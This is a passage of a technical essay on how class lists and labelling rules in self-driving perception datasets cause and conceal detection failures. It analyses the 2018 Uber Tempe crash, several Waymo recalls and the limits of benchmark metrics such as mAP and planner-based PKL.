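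Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler clustering method. On chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have noticed the pattern. On bone and joint X-rays, metal implants were almost equally common in both clusters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason why clustering can fail: training makes deep networks insensitive to variation that doesn't help with the task.

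Later methods also use what networks retain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a medical imaging study, mentions one that retrains only a network's last layer, which can help a neglected group only if the earlier layers still distinguish it. In driving, engineers may therefore be able to add a class without retraining the whole network. Until they add the class, a planner that receives only class names and boxes can't use a distinction inside the perception model.

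### Coarse and fine labels

If merging and leaving out classes cause these failures, a longer list should reduce them, and the COCO experiment offers some support for this. The researchers tested detectors on UVO, a video dataset in which 57% of the objects belong to none of COCO's 80 classes. Mask R-CNN had an average recall of 30.0% when trained on 20 COCO classes and 42.3% when trained on all 80. The longer list also supplied many more labelled objects, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more labels. The method with pasted backgrounds reached 43.7% with the 20 classes, which suggests that handling the background well can raise recall as much as adding 60 classes.

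Splitting a class that the list already covers can lower accuracy, because each new class has fewer examples. *DROW* (2016) describes a laser-based detector for wheelchairs and walking frames, trained mostly on wheelchairs. It located both kinds of mobility aid well but often called a walking frame a wheelchair, which lowered its score for walking frames. A single class for mobility aids would have hidden this confusion, though losing the distinction might be acceptable for a planner that only has to avoid hitting the person.

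Very fine classes can remain difficult even with many images. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) divides pedestrians into nine classes, including cane users and people pushing an empty or occupied wheelchair. The best of the seven detectors trained on the data had a mean average precision of 49.5%. The dataset has over 28,000 images, but they are a poor substitute for a variety of people and equipment because they show student volunteers using three wheelchairs, two walking frames and two canes in one car park on one day.

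Liu and colleagues designed the classes to be mergeable, so engineers could train the same detector once with nine classes and once with a single pedestrian class, then count how many wheelchair users each version finds. The nine-class version might find fewer if it has trouble choosing between similar classes, or more if separate labels help it learn what a wheelchair looks like. The 49.5% score doesn't show which is true, because it also drops when a detector finds a person but chooses the wrong class.

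### When the class list is the cause

A class choice explains a failure only if annotators followed the labeling guideline and the model fails more often on a recognizable kind of object than on comparable objects of other kinds. A model that misses children more often than adults at the same size and distance would meet the second condition, but one that misses children only because they look smaller would not.

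The sensors must also record enough information for the model to avoid the mistake. PointPillars' average precision for bicycles in nuScenes was about 1%, but it rose to 30% when Caesar and colleagues counted only bicycles on roads and pavements. They think the likely reason is that bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. The class list combines ridden and parked bicycles, but giving parked ones their own class wouldn't put any more lidar points on them.

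The strongest test of whether a class list causes an error is to change the labels, or how training uses them, while keeping the recordings the same. Sohoni and colleagues' skin cancer experiment shows why this is necessary. Their model had an AUC of 0.957 overall but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were ones that had needed a biopsy. Training with the subgroup labels didn't change the lower figure, and doctors also found these lesions harder to classify, so the gap probably comes from the images rather than from hidden stratification caused by a coarse "benign" class. On CelebA, however, training with subgroup labels more than doubled accuracy on the worst subgroup.

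Engineers could train three detectors on nuScenes, one with wheelchair users treated as background, one with their regions masked, and one with them labelled as pedestrians. If the second detector finds many more wheelchair users than the first, treating them as background was suppressing detections. If only the third finds more, the detector needed positive examples. If all three miss them equally often, the cause may be the sensors, the detector or the small number of recordings. nuScenes has too few recordings of wheelchair users to measure a small difference.

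## Crashes and recalls in which categories mattered

Investigators can't repeat a crash with different labels, so they have to infer the role a class list played from vehicle logs and company statements, and companies seldom publish either. The fullest record is of the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. For Waymo, the main sources are the recall reports the company files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

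The table shows how strong the evidence for a category fault is in each of seven cases. A fault is "documented" if the official record describes a class, or a rule the software attaches to a class, as part of what went wrong. It is "plausible" if a category would explain the facts but other explanations also fit the record.

| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | a car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road | documented, in the rules for predicting paths |
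| Waymo, December 2023 | two cars hit the same towed pickup | plausible |
| Waymo, May 2024 | a car hit a utility pole with a low "damage score" | plausible, with a gap in the map |
| Waymo, 2022–2024 | cars hit chains and gates 16 times | failure of detection or planning |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | cars passed stopped school buses | documented, in the planner's rules |
| Waymo, 2026 | cars entered closed freeway lanes | failure of detection or planning |
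| Waymo, recall of November 2026 | cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | plausible |

### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

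Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or, if unknown, "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

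| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
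| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

None of these predictions had Herzberg walking across the road. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that showed her moving sideways. Even when a class lasted long enough for the software to gather new positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does.

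The delay left the car too little room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the software could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second. At about 20 metres per second, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash and 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before. If the software had predicted the crossing at the earlier time, the car would have had just enough room to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

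The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before it could brake. Uber had added this pause to prevent violent braking for false alarms. When the pause ended, the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. These rules also reflected Uber's judgement about how harmful false alarms were, but they applied to every class.

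### Whether the software could recognize a jaywalker

Press accounts of the crash differ. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the car did not recognize Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber hadn't programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. It also listed "pedestrian" among the classes the car alternated between, but the log contains no "pedestrian" classification.

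The confusion comes partly from the NTSB's wording. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Read literally, this means that the software could recognize pedestrians only near crosswalks.

Other passages contradict the reading that the pedestrian class itself required a crosswalk. In its final analysis, the NTSB states that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not give them a goal of jaywalking. Both documents also say the software could use a person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

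The missing goal is documented, but the reason the software chose the wrong classes is not. The software may have been confused by the bicycle, or trained on too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night. It may also have relied on crosswalks as a cue, but the log can't confirm this. The documented fault is in how the software used its classes. The two reports don't describe how Uber's annotators labelled someone pushing a bicycle, so blaming the labels is inference.

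The omission concerned a situation Uber already knew about. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers, who were trained to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, reported occasionally meeting them. Crossing there broke Arizona law, but a planner must account for what pedestrians are likely to do, even when it is illegal. A rule that gives them a crossing goal only near crosswalks describes how they should behave.

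Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for jaywalking. It then replayed the crash data through a newer version and reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay shows that the sensors had recorded enough data to avoid the crash. It doesn't show how much the path rules contributed on their own, because the new version contained several changes at once, including whatever improved the classification.

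The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Better path rules, an attentive driver, or the built-in emergency braking might have saved her.

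### A pickup facing the wrong way

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and nobody was hurt.

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to mispredict how the pickup would move. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face, so heading usually helps predict their path, but a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it. Two Waymo cars made the same mistake within minutes, so the error was systematic rather than a chance misreading by one sensor.

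With a class or attribute for towed vehicles, the prediction software could have ignored the pickup's heading. But giving more weight to the pickup's measured motion might have worked just as well without a new category. Waymo has not explained whether its class list covered towed vehicles or what its update changed, so a category fault is plausible but unconfirmed.

### A damage score for a utility pole

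On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
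2. The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

The second condition is the clearest documented case of a perception system outputting a valuation of an object as well as a description. Waymo doesn't define the score, but it is most naturally read as an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do. Perception therefore supplied at least part of the penalty for hitting something, whereas in the pram example the engineer set that penalty in the planner. A planner that receives a low score may penalise contact with the object less than abandoning the manoeuvre, even when the object's presence is certain.

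Such a score makes sense because a planner can't distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a post if it is told only that something is in the way. The score also gives the planner more information than the nuScenes debris clause, which is a yes-or-no test.

The filing does not explain why the pole got a low score. The software may have labeled it as something soft, such as a bush, which would be a classification error. It may have given low scores to poles in general, which would be a category fault. Or it may have scored only this pole too low. Waymo's remedy is some evidence that the problem affected a whole kind of object, because the company updated the software's response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects". Waymo also added the missing road edges to its maps. With a hard edge on the map, the car could have avoided the pole despite the low score.

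### Chains, gates, floods and closed lanes

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA cited seven of them when it questioned the company in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection".

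That wording could describe a failure of perception or planning. A chain across a driveway is thin and returns few lidar points, so the software may not have detected it. Waymo's public dataset has no box class for chains or gates, but the cars may use different classes. Without more information, there is no good reason to blame a category.

Flooded roads are a clearer example of a planning failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The software classified the flooding correctly, but the car's response was too weak.

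It is harder to judge whether categories mattered when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

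A class list could contribute to the second problem. Annotators can box each cone correctly, but a closed lane isn't an object they can box. Drivers infer the closure from the row of cones, and a model can detect every cone without identifying that the lane is closed. The filing doesn't indicate whether this happened, and cars that recognized the closure but prioritized another hazard would have behaved the same way.

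Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

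### School buses as priority vehicles

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on too soon. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

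Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes both public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

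The group "priority vehicles" combined buses trying to pull away from the kerb with buses letting children off, and the software applied the same rule to both. The rule makes sense in the first case, but it has the wrong effect in the second because the car should stay where it is. This documented fault came from the category and did not require any mislabelling.

The category was a necessary part of this failure. If the rule had excluded school buses with their signals on, the new predictions would not have made a car drive on to get out of their way. An engineer could still reasonably call it a planning failure, because the rule had existed before August without causing the problem. Waymo's fix also left the category in place and changed the order of priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus came before getting out of the way.

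### After the school bus fix

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. Austin's school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it yet.

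That can't explain the later cases. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate of incidents may still have fallen after the fix, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before it, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA's notice doesn't give the totals needed to calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

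At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

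The category was sound because the question made the distinction that the law requires, but the person applying it gave the wrong answer. This was equivalent to a label error made during driving. A rule that the car stays stopped when its sensor data conflicts with the assistant's answer might have helped, but a better class list would not have.

### Police and workers directing traffic

A second recall in November 2026 concerned people who direct traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that the company had already fixed the problem when it filed the recall. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan adds that the cars struggled at intersections where officers or city workers were directing traffic.

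A category fault would fit these facts. If a class list treats an officer as a pedestrian, as the nuScenes benchmark does, a planner that receives only the class has no basis for putting the officer's signal ahead of a green light. But the cars' failure to stay stopped suggests that some had stopped at first. Their software may have recognized the signal and then lost track of the officer, misread a later gesture, or given priority to another rule, as it did with school buses. It isn't clear from the press reports which of these happened.

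### Waymo's safety record

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving. Rivers notes that the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's December 2025 claim of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". Human drivers make some of the same mistakes. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

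A driving system can have a good overall safety record even if one of its categories is faulty. Waymo's figures count crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect them. Mistakes with rare objects also barely change an average over millions of miles.

The available records do not link every accident to a category fault. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school. The opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), gives no cause, so the case is not evidence that Waymo's software fails to tell children from adults.

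### What companies would need to disclose

NHTSA's recall form already has a space for the cause of a defect. Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported") there in its filings on the pole and on chains and gates, and left it blank in its filings on school buses and construction zones. The useful details about damage scores and priority vehicles come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects.

To settle the role of categories, investigators would need:

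- the class list in the software version involved, including what training treated as void or background
- the annotation guideline's rule for the kind of object involved, such as a towed vehicle or a person pushing a bicycle
- any groups that the planner uses, such as priority vehicles, and the rules attached to them
- the definition of any score that perception passes on, and whether it depends on class
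- a log of the classes, confidence values and predicted paths for the object, like the one from Tempe

The log and the definition of the damage score would probably be enough to explain the pole case. If the object was logged as a "pole" with high confidence and a low damage score, and other poles had low scores too, the fault would lie in the category. If it was logged as a "bush", perception would have misclassified the pole. In the hand-signal case, investigators would need to know whether the software had a class or attribute for someone directing traffic, and whether it was still reporting that person when the car moved off.

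Companies have reasons to keep their classes and rules private, since competitors could learn from them, but a public summary needn't include the training data or the model. The NTSB published Uber's four classes and the path rules for each, which was enough to show how a change of class affected the predicted path. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended stricter federal requirements for companies testing automated cars, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in its reply. A requirement to report classes and their rules after a serious incident would be narrower and easier to check.

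Engineers could also replay an incident, changing one thing at a time. For Tempe, they could run the recording through the original software with the class fixed as "pedestrian", then run it again with the original changing classes but the earlier positions kept. If the first replay predicted the crossing in time to brake, the wrong classes were enough to cause the failure. If the second did too, keeping the earlier positions would have prevented the failure even with the wrong classes.

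## Why evaluation can miss the failure

Testing on new recordings reveals whether a detector has merely memorised its training data, but not whether a category is faulty if the test labels follow the same class list. In the notation used earlier, training compares the model's output with *g*(*k*), the target that the class list and guideline assign to an object of kind *k*. The test makes the same comparison on other recordings, so if *g* maps wheelchair users to void in training, it also does so in the test.

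Suppose two kinds of object share a class label. A detector that misses 500 objects of the first kind gets the same score as an otherwise identical detector that misses 500 of the second, even if one kind is far more dangerous to miss.

### One detector, three scores

A detector could average 70 over the ten nuScenes classes and still miss every wheelchair user. *NuScenes Dataset* lists 503 boxes for wheelchair users and 220,194 for the pedestrian class, and these counts can stand in for those of a test set.

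| Treatment of wheelchair users | Effect of missing all of them | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Void, as in the real benchmark | none | 70.0 |
| Merged into pedestrians | pedestrian recall falls by at most 0.23 points | 69.98 |
| Scored as an eleventh class | the new class scores zero | 63.6 |

In the merged case, the class grows to 220,697 boxes, and the 503 misses are 0.23% of them. Objects that the detector never finds shrink the precision–recall curve along the recall axis, so

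$$AP_{new} = AP \times \frac{220{,}194}{220{,}697} \approx 0.998\,AP$$

If the pedestrian class scored 80 before, it now scores 79.8, and the mean over ten classes falls by less than 0.02. In the last case, the total of 700 points is divided by eleven classes instead of ten.

The figure of 63.6 gives 503 wheelchair boxes as much weight as 493,322 car boxes. That weighting is a choice about values, so 63.6 isn't the detector's "true" score either.

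Making a class void can even favour the worse detector. If the software still counts detections on void objects, as in one version of the van example, a detector that reports these people as pedestrians gets up to 503 false positives, while one that ignores them gets none.

Scoring the class separately also hides differences between very weak detectors. To limit noise, Caesar and colleagues discard the part of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10%, and a class with no points left on the curve scores zero. A detector that finds 9% of wheelchair users therefore gets the same score as one that finds none.

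### Why a second test set may agree

Fong and colleagues compared validation and test results for 32 detectors on nuScenes, Waymo's dataset and KITTI. The correlation was 99.7% on nuScenes, 89.8% on Waymo and 82.4% on KITTI. They had tried many ways to split the nuScenes recordings and picked one that balanced the cities, night and rain. A high correlation makes a ranking less dependent on luck, but it doesn't measure performance on classes that both sets leave out.

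A short class list can conceal a detector's poor results on finer classes. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* compares results for the lidar detector CenterPoint when trained on the ten standard classes and when trained on 18 finer ones. With ten classes, it averaged 64.8 and scored 88.4 on pedestrians. With 18, it averaged 39.2 and scored 86.3 on adults, 22.2 on construction workers, 1.8 on police officers and 0.1 on children.

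The ten-class model may have found many of the children and reported them as pedestrians, which is all the benchmark required, or it may have missed nearly all of them. A pedestrian score of 88.4 is compatible with either possibility because children make up less than 1% of the class.

Two detectors can also tie on common classes and differ greatly on rare ones. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines lidar with image models trained on large collections from the internet. On the five most common of the 18 classes, it averages 79.9, the same as an older detector, CMT. On the six rarest, it averages 27.6, while CMT averages 4.8.

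### Distance, visibility and other filters

Benchmarks also leave out some objects that belong to a scored class. According to Waymo's *3d detection* page, scoring ignores labelled boxes without any lidar points. Boxes with more than five points are normally assigned to difficulty level 1, and those with one to five to level 2. The level 2 result covers both groups. Children return fewer points than adults, so a team that reports only the level 1 result leaves out children at distances where it still counts adults.

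nuScenes has cut-offs for distance as well. The settings in d3d, a software toolkit for 3D detection, list 50 metres for cars and other large vehicles, 40 metres for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and 30 metres for cones and barriers. Whether 40 metres is enough depends on speed. With half a second to react and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 60 metres from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, the car would have to detect a person at a distance where the benchmark doesn't test for people.

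The distance cut-offs suit the recordings, in which the cars averaged 16 km/h, but are poorly suited to faster roads. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* task extends to 150 metres, and Yang and colleagues tested their detector at up to 230 metres on a private highway dataset.

Extending the range isn't enough, because the matching rule also matters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that a camera-based detector made better predictions for distant objects than CenterPoint, but the standard scores didn't reflect this. They suggest that the usual matching distances are too strict at 50 to 80 metres, and propose limits that grow with distance.

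The matching distances used in evaluation can be too generous for nearby objects. In the nuScenes supplement by Caesar and colleagues, PointPillars scores 49.9 on pedestrians when a match must lie within half a metre, and 66.8 when it may be up to four metres away. A four-metre error can place a person on the pavement when they are actually in the middle of the lane. Other rules don't count certain class errors. The KITTI code, for example, doesn't penalise reporting a van as a car. This is harmless if the planner treats the two alike, but the score doesn't measure whether it does.

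Equal weighting of classes also helps explain why PointPillars and MonoDIS have almost the same mean. MonoDIS scores 22.7 points lower on pedestrians, but its higher scores on barriers and traffic cones more than offset the difference.

Engineers can recover some of this information by splitting the results. Waymo's software reports scores by object type and distance. The nuScenes benchmark has such breakdowns too, but Fong and colleagues kept them out of the main metric and the default leaderboard to reduce complexity. A breakdown by distance helps only with objects that have a scored class, so it can't produce a result for wheelchair users if the software has already discarded their labels.

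### What different remedies can find

The table shows four remedies applied to three failures discussed earlier: a detector that fails to detect wheelchair users, one that misses children more often than adults, and one that fails to detect a mattress on the road.

| Remedy | Wheelchair users, void | Children, merged with adults | Mattress, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every annotated class | yes, if the new list includes them | yes | no |
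| Measure the effect on the planner, using the scored labels | no | only where a miss changes the plan, and without naming children | no |
| Relabel the test set under a second list | yes, if that list includes them | yes, if it records age | only if annotators search for new objects |
| Search for objects outside the list | yes | no, because children already have a label | possibly |

### Scoring the rare classes

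The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes, but the test that Ma and colleagues describe as covering every annotated class has only 18. It merges the two kinds of bus into one class and police cars and ambulances into another, and it has no class for wheelchair users. Yang and colleagues, who use the same test, give their image model the prompts "a scooter" and "a wheelchair" for the personal mobility class. So even a benchmark designed to expose neglected classes has no separate score for wheelchair users.

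Peri and colleagues use a hierarchical score with three levels of strictness, which helps to explain why a detector does badly. They report that TransFusion, a detector that uses lidar and cameras, scores 4.0 on children at the strictest level when they filter its output. The score rises to 25.1 when they ignore child detections that match another kind of pedestrian, so many of the false alarms for children were real people of another kind. Ignoring detections that match any other object adds only 0.7 points.

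The measure helps less with the error that motivated it, labeling a child as an adult. The score for children uses only detections labeled as children, so a child labeled as an adult counts as a miss at all three levels, even though the detector found someone. The looser levels only stop that detection from counting as a false positive for adults.

CenterPoint scores 0.1 on children at every level, which doesn't show whether it missed them or classified them as adults. Engineers could settle this with a simpler measure, the share of labelled children for whom the detector reported a person of any kind. They could publish it beside the hierarchical score and do the same for wheelchair users and police officers.

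Even with a longer class list, evaluation still averages over differences within each class. *Improving the Intra-Class Long-Tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* points out that even the best detectors make basic mistakes on vehicles with irregular shapes, while common examples determine most of the overall score. A class hierarchy can't separate out these mistakes if the irregular vehicles have the same label as the common ones.

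Some rare classes may also matter less than they seem to. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that an adult usually pushes a stroller, so detecting the adult might be enough for the car to avoid both. But they point out that a stroller can be unattended. They didn't measure how better scores on rare classes would change a car's driving.

### Measuring the effect on the plan

Planning KL-divergence (PKL) addresses that question more directly. Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, define it at time *t* as

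$$PKL(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\leq t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\leq t}))\big)$$

Here *o*\* is the set of labelled objects, *s* is the sensor data and *A* is the detector. A planner with parameters *θ* assigns probabilities to the car's future positions *x*, once from the labels and once from the detections. *D*_KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

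Suppose that at one future moment the car has either stopped or driven on. A wheelchair user is in its path. If the planner receives the person's position, it gives stopping a probability of 90%, and otherwise 10%. With the person in the labels and a detector that misses them, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

If the labels omit wheelchair users, the planner assigns stopping a 10% probability whether it receives the labels or the output of a detector that misses the person. The divergence is then zero, the best possible result. A detector that correctly reports the person leads the planner to stop and gets a worse score of 1.76. Because a planner-based metric uses the labels as its reference, it can't reveal a detector's failure to report people the labels also omit.

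PKL does add information when the labels are good. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares it with mean average precision on nuScenes. The two measures broadly agree, but they differ at intersections, in dense traffic, at high speed, in rain and at night. When the recording car was stationary, the MEGVII detector had a mean average precision of 0.49 and a PKL of 0.13. In the lowest range of moving speeds, its mean average precision was almost the same, at 0.51, but its PKL was about ten times as high, at 1.35.

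Averaging can still hide a rare failure. The nuScenes test set has 6,008 samples, so one divergence of 1.76 adds only about 0.0003 to the mean, which is 0.77 overall for MEGVII. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that researchers also report the median over all samples, which a single extreme case hardly affects. A list of the samples with the largest divergences would make such cases easier to find.

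The result also depends on the choice of planner. Philion and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.2 million car trajectories and describe it as one possible version. According to the 2020 comparison, this planner doesn't receive a route, so at an intersection it may be unable to determine which way the car is supposed to turn. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a different planner-based metric and reports that it catches serious errors that PKL misses. In one example, given the labelled objects, the planner brakes gently behind another vehicle, with the deceleration changing at 0.72 m/s³. With noisy detections, the rate is 76.4 m/s³.

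Engineers could also base a score on collision risk, either by checking whether the planned path runs into anything or by giving more weight to objects the car would reach soon. But if the software checks the path only against labelled boxes, it will count a path through an unlabelled mattress as collision-free.

Another weakness of testing planners on recordings is that the recorded car doesn't respond to the new plan. Fong and colleagues describe a planner that used only the car's own past and present motion, yet outperformed planners with cameras, lidar and maps on the usual nuScenes test. Such a test can hardly measure the harm from poor perception. Fong and colleagues recommend simulation in which the car's actions change what happens next. That would reveal a collision with a wheelchair user, but only if the simulation included one.

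### What fairness audits had to add

Fairness audits of pedestrian detectors are the clearest example of relabelling a test set. A detector's usual output and labels don't record whether a pedestrian is a child or has dark skin, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for either group. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al.) first had to add 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone across 8,311 images.

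Combining Faster R-CNN's miss rates for adults and children gives

$$\frac{19{,}524 \times 5.24\% + 591 \times 26.06\%}{20{,}115} \approx 5.85\%$$

If the detector had found children as reliably as adults, the combined figure would have been 5.24%. A fivefold difference in the risk of being missed therefore changed the combined figure by only 0.6 percentage points. An engineer could easily mistake a change that small for a minor difference between two model versions.

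The new labels made it possible to measure the gap without retraining any model, but only for the attributes the team recorded. For example, an audit by age and skin tone does not measure how well a model detects people with white canes.

The smaller number of skin-tone labels also limits what an audit can detect. Suppose 500 of the 3,513 people had dark skin and a detector missed about a quarter of each group. The margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, so a gap of two or three points could go unnoticed. Judging skin tone from a small or badly lit image adds uncertainty.

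Relabelling objects that already have boxes is fairly quick. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 keyframes with about seven pedestrians in each, or roughly 42,000 boxes. At 20 boxes per person, that is about 2,100 people. At one minute each, an annotator could record who is using a cane in about 35 hours. Looking for people and objects that nobody boxed takes much longer, because annotators have to search every scene.

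Two teams with different purposes, such as predicting movement and predicting injury, could also write separate category lists for the same test set. Large differences between the resulting scores would show where the choice of categories matters. Both teams could still overlook the same object, especially if they started from the same published datasets.

### Searching for what has no label

Software can narrow the search. OWLv2, one of the image models in FOMO-3D, draws boxes around whatever a user describes in words. An engineer could run it on the test recordings with prompts such as "a wheelchair", "a dog" or "a mattress", then have people review the detections that match no scored label. Yang and colleagues say the full FOMO-3D system is too slow to run in a moving car, but speed matters much less in an audit.

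This kind of audit works best for objects with a clear name. Yang and colleagues left out prompts for barriers and debris because OWLv2 produced too many false positives for them, yet debris, which can be almost anything, is one of the things an audit most needs to find. Yang and colleagues also warn that the meaning the model has learned for a word may differ from a dataset's definition of the class. Someone still has to think of the prompts, so the audit also depends on a list of classes.

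Searching by position doesn't require a prompt that names the object. The nuScenes maps mark the drivable area, so software could flag every cluster of lidar points there that stands above the road surface and outside all the annotated boxes. Reviewers would then identify each cluster from the camera images. This could find a mattress that nobody had thought to name, although a thin object or one lying flat might return too few points. It wouldn't find children already labeled as pedestrians, or objects absent from the recordings.

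### What safety standards ask about classes

Three documents bear on whether a company has to check its class list. None of them prescribes one list for every car.

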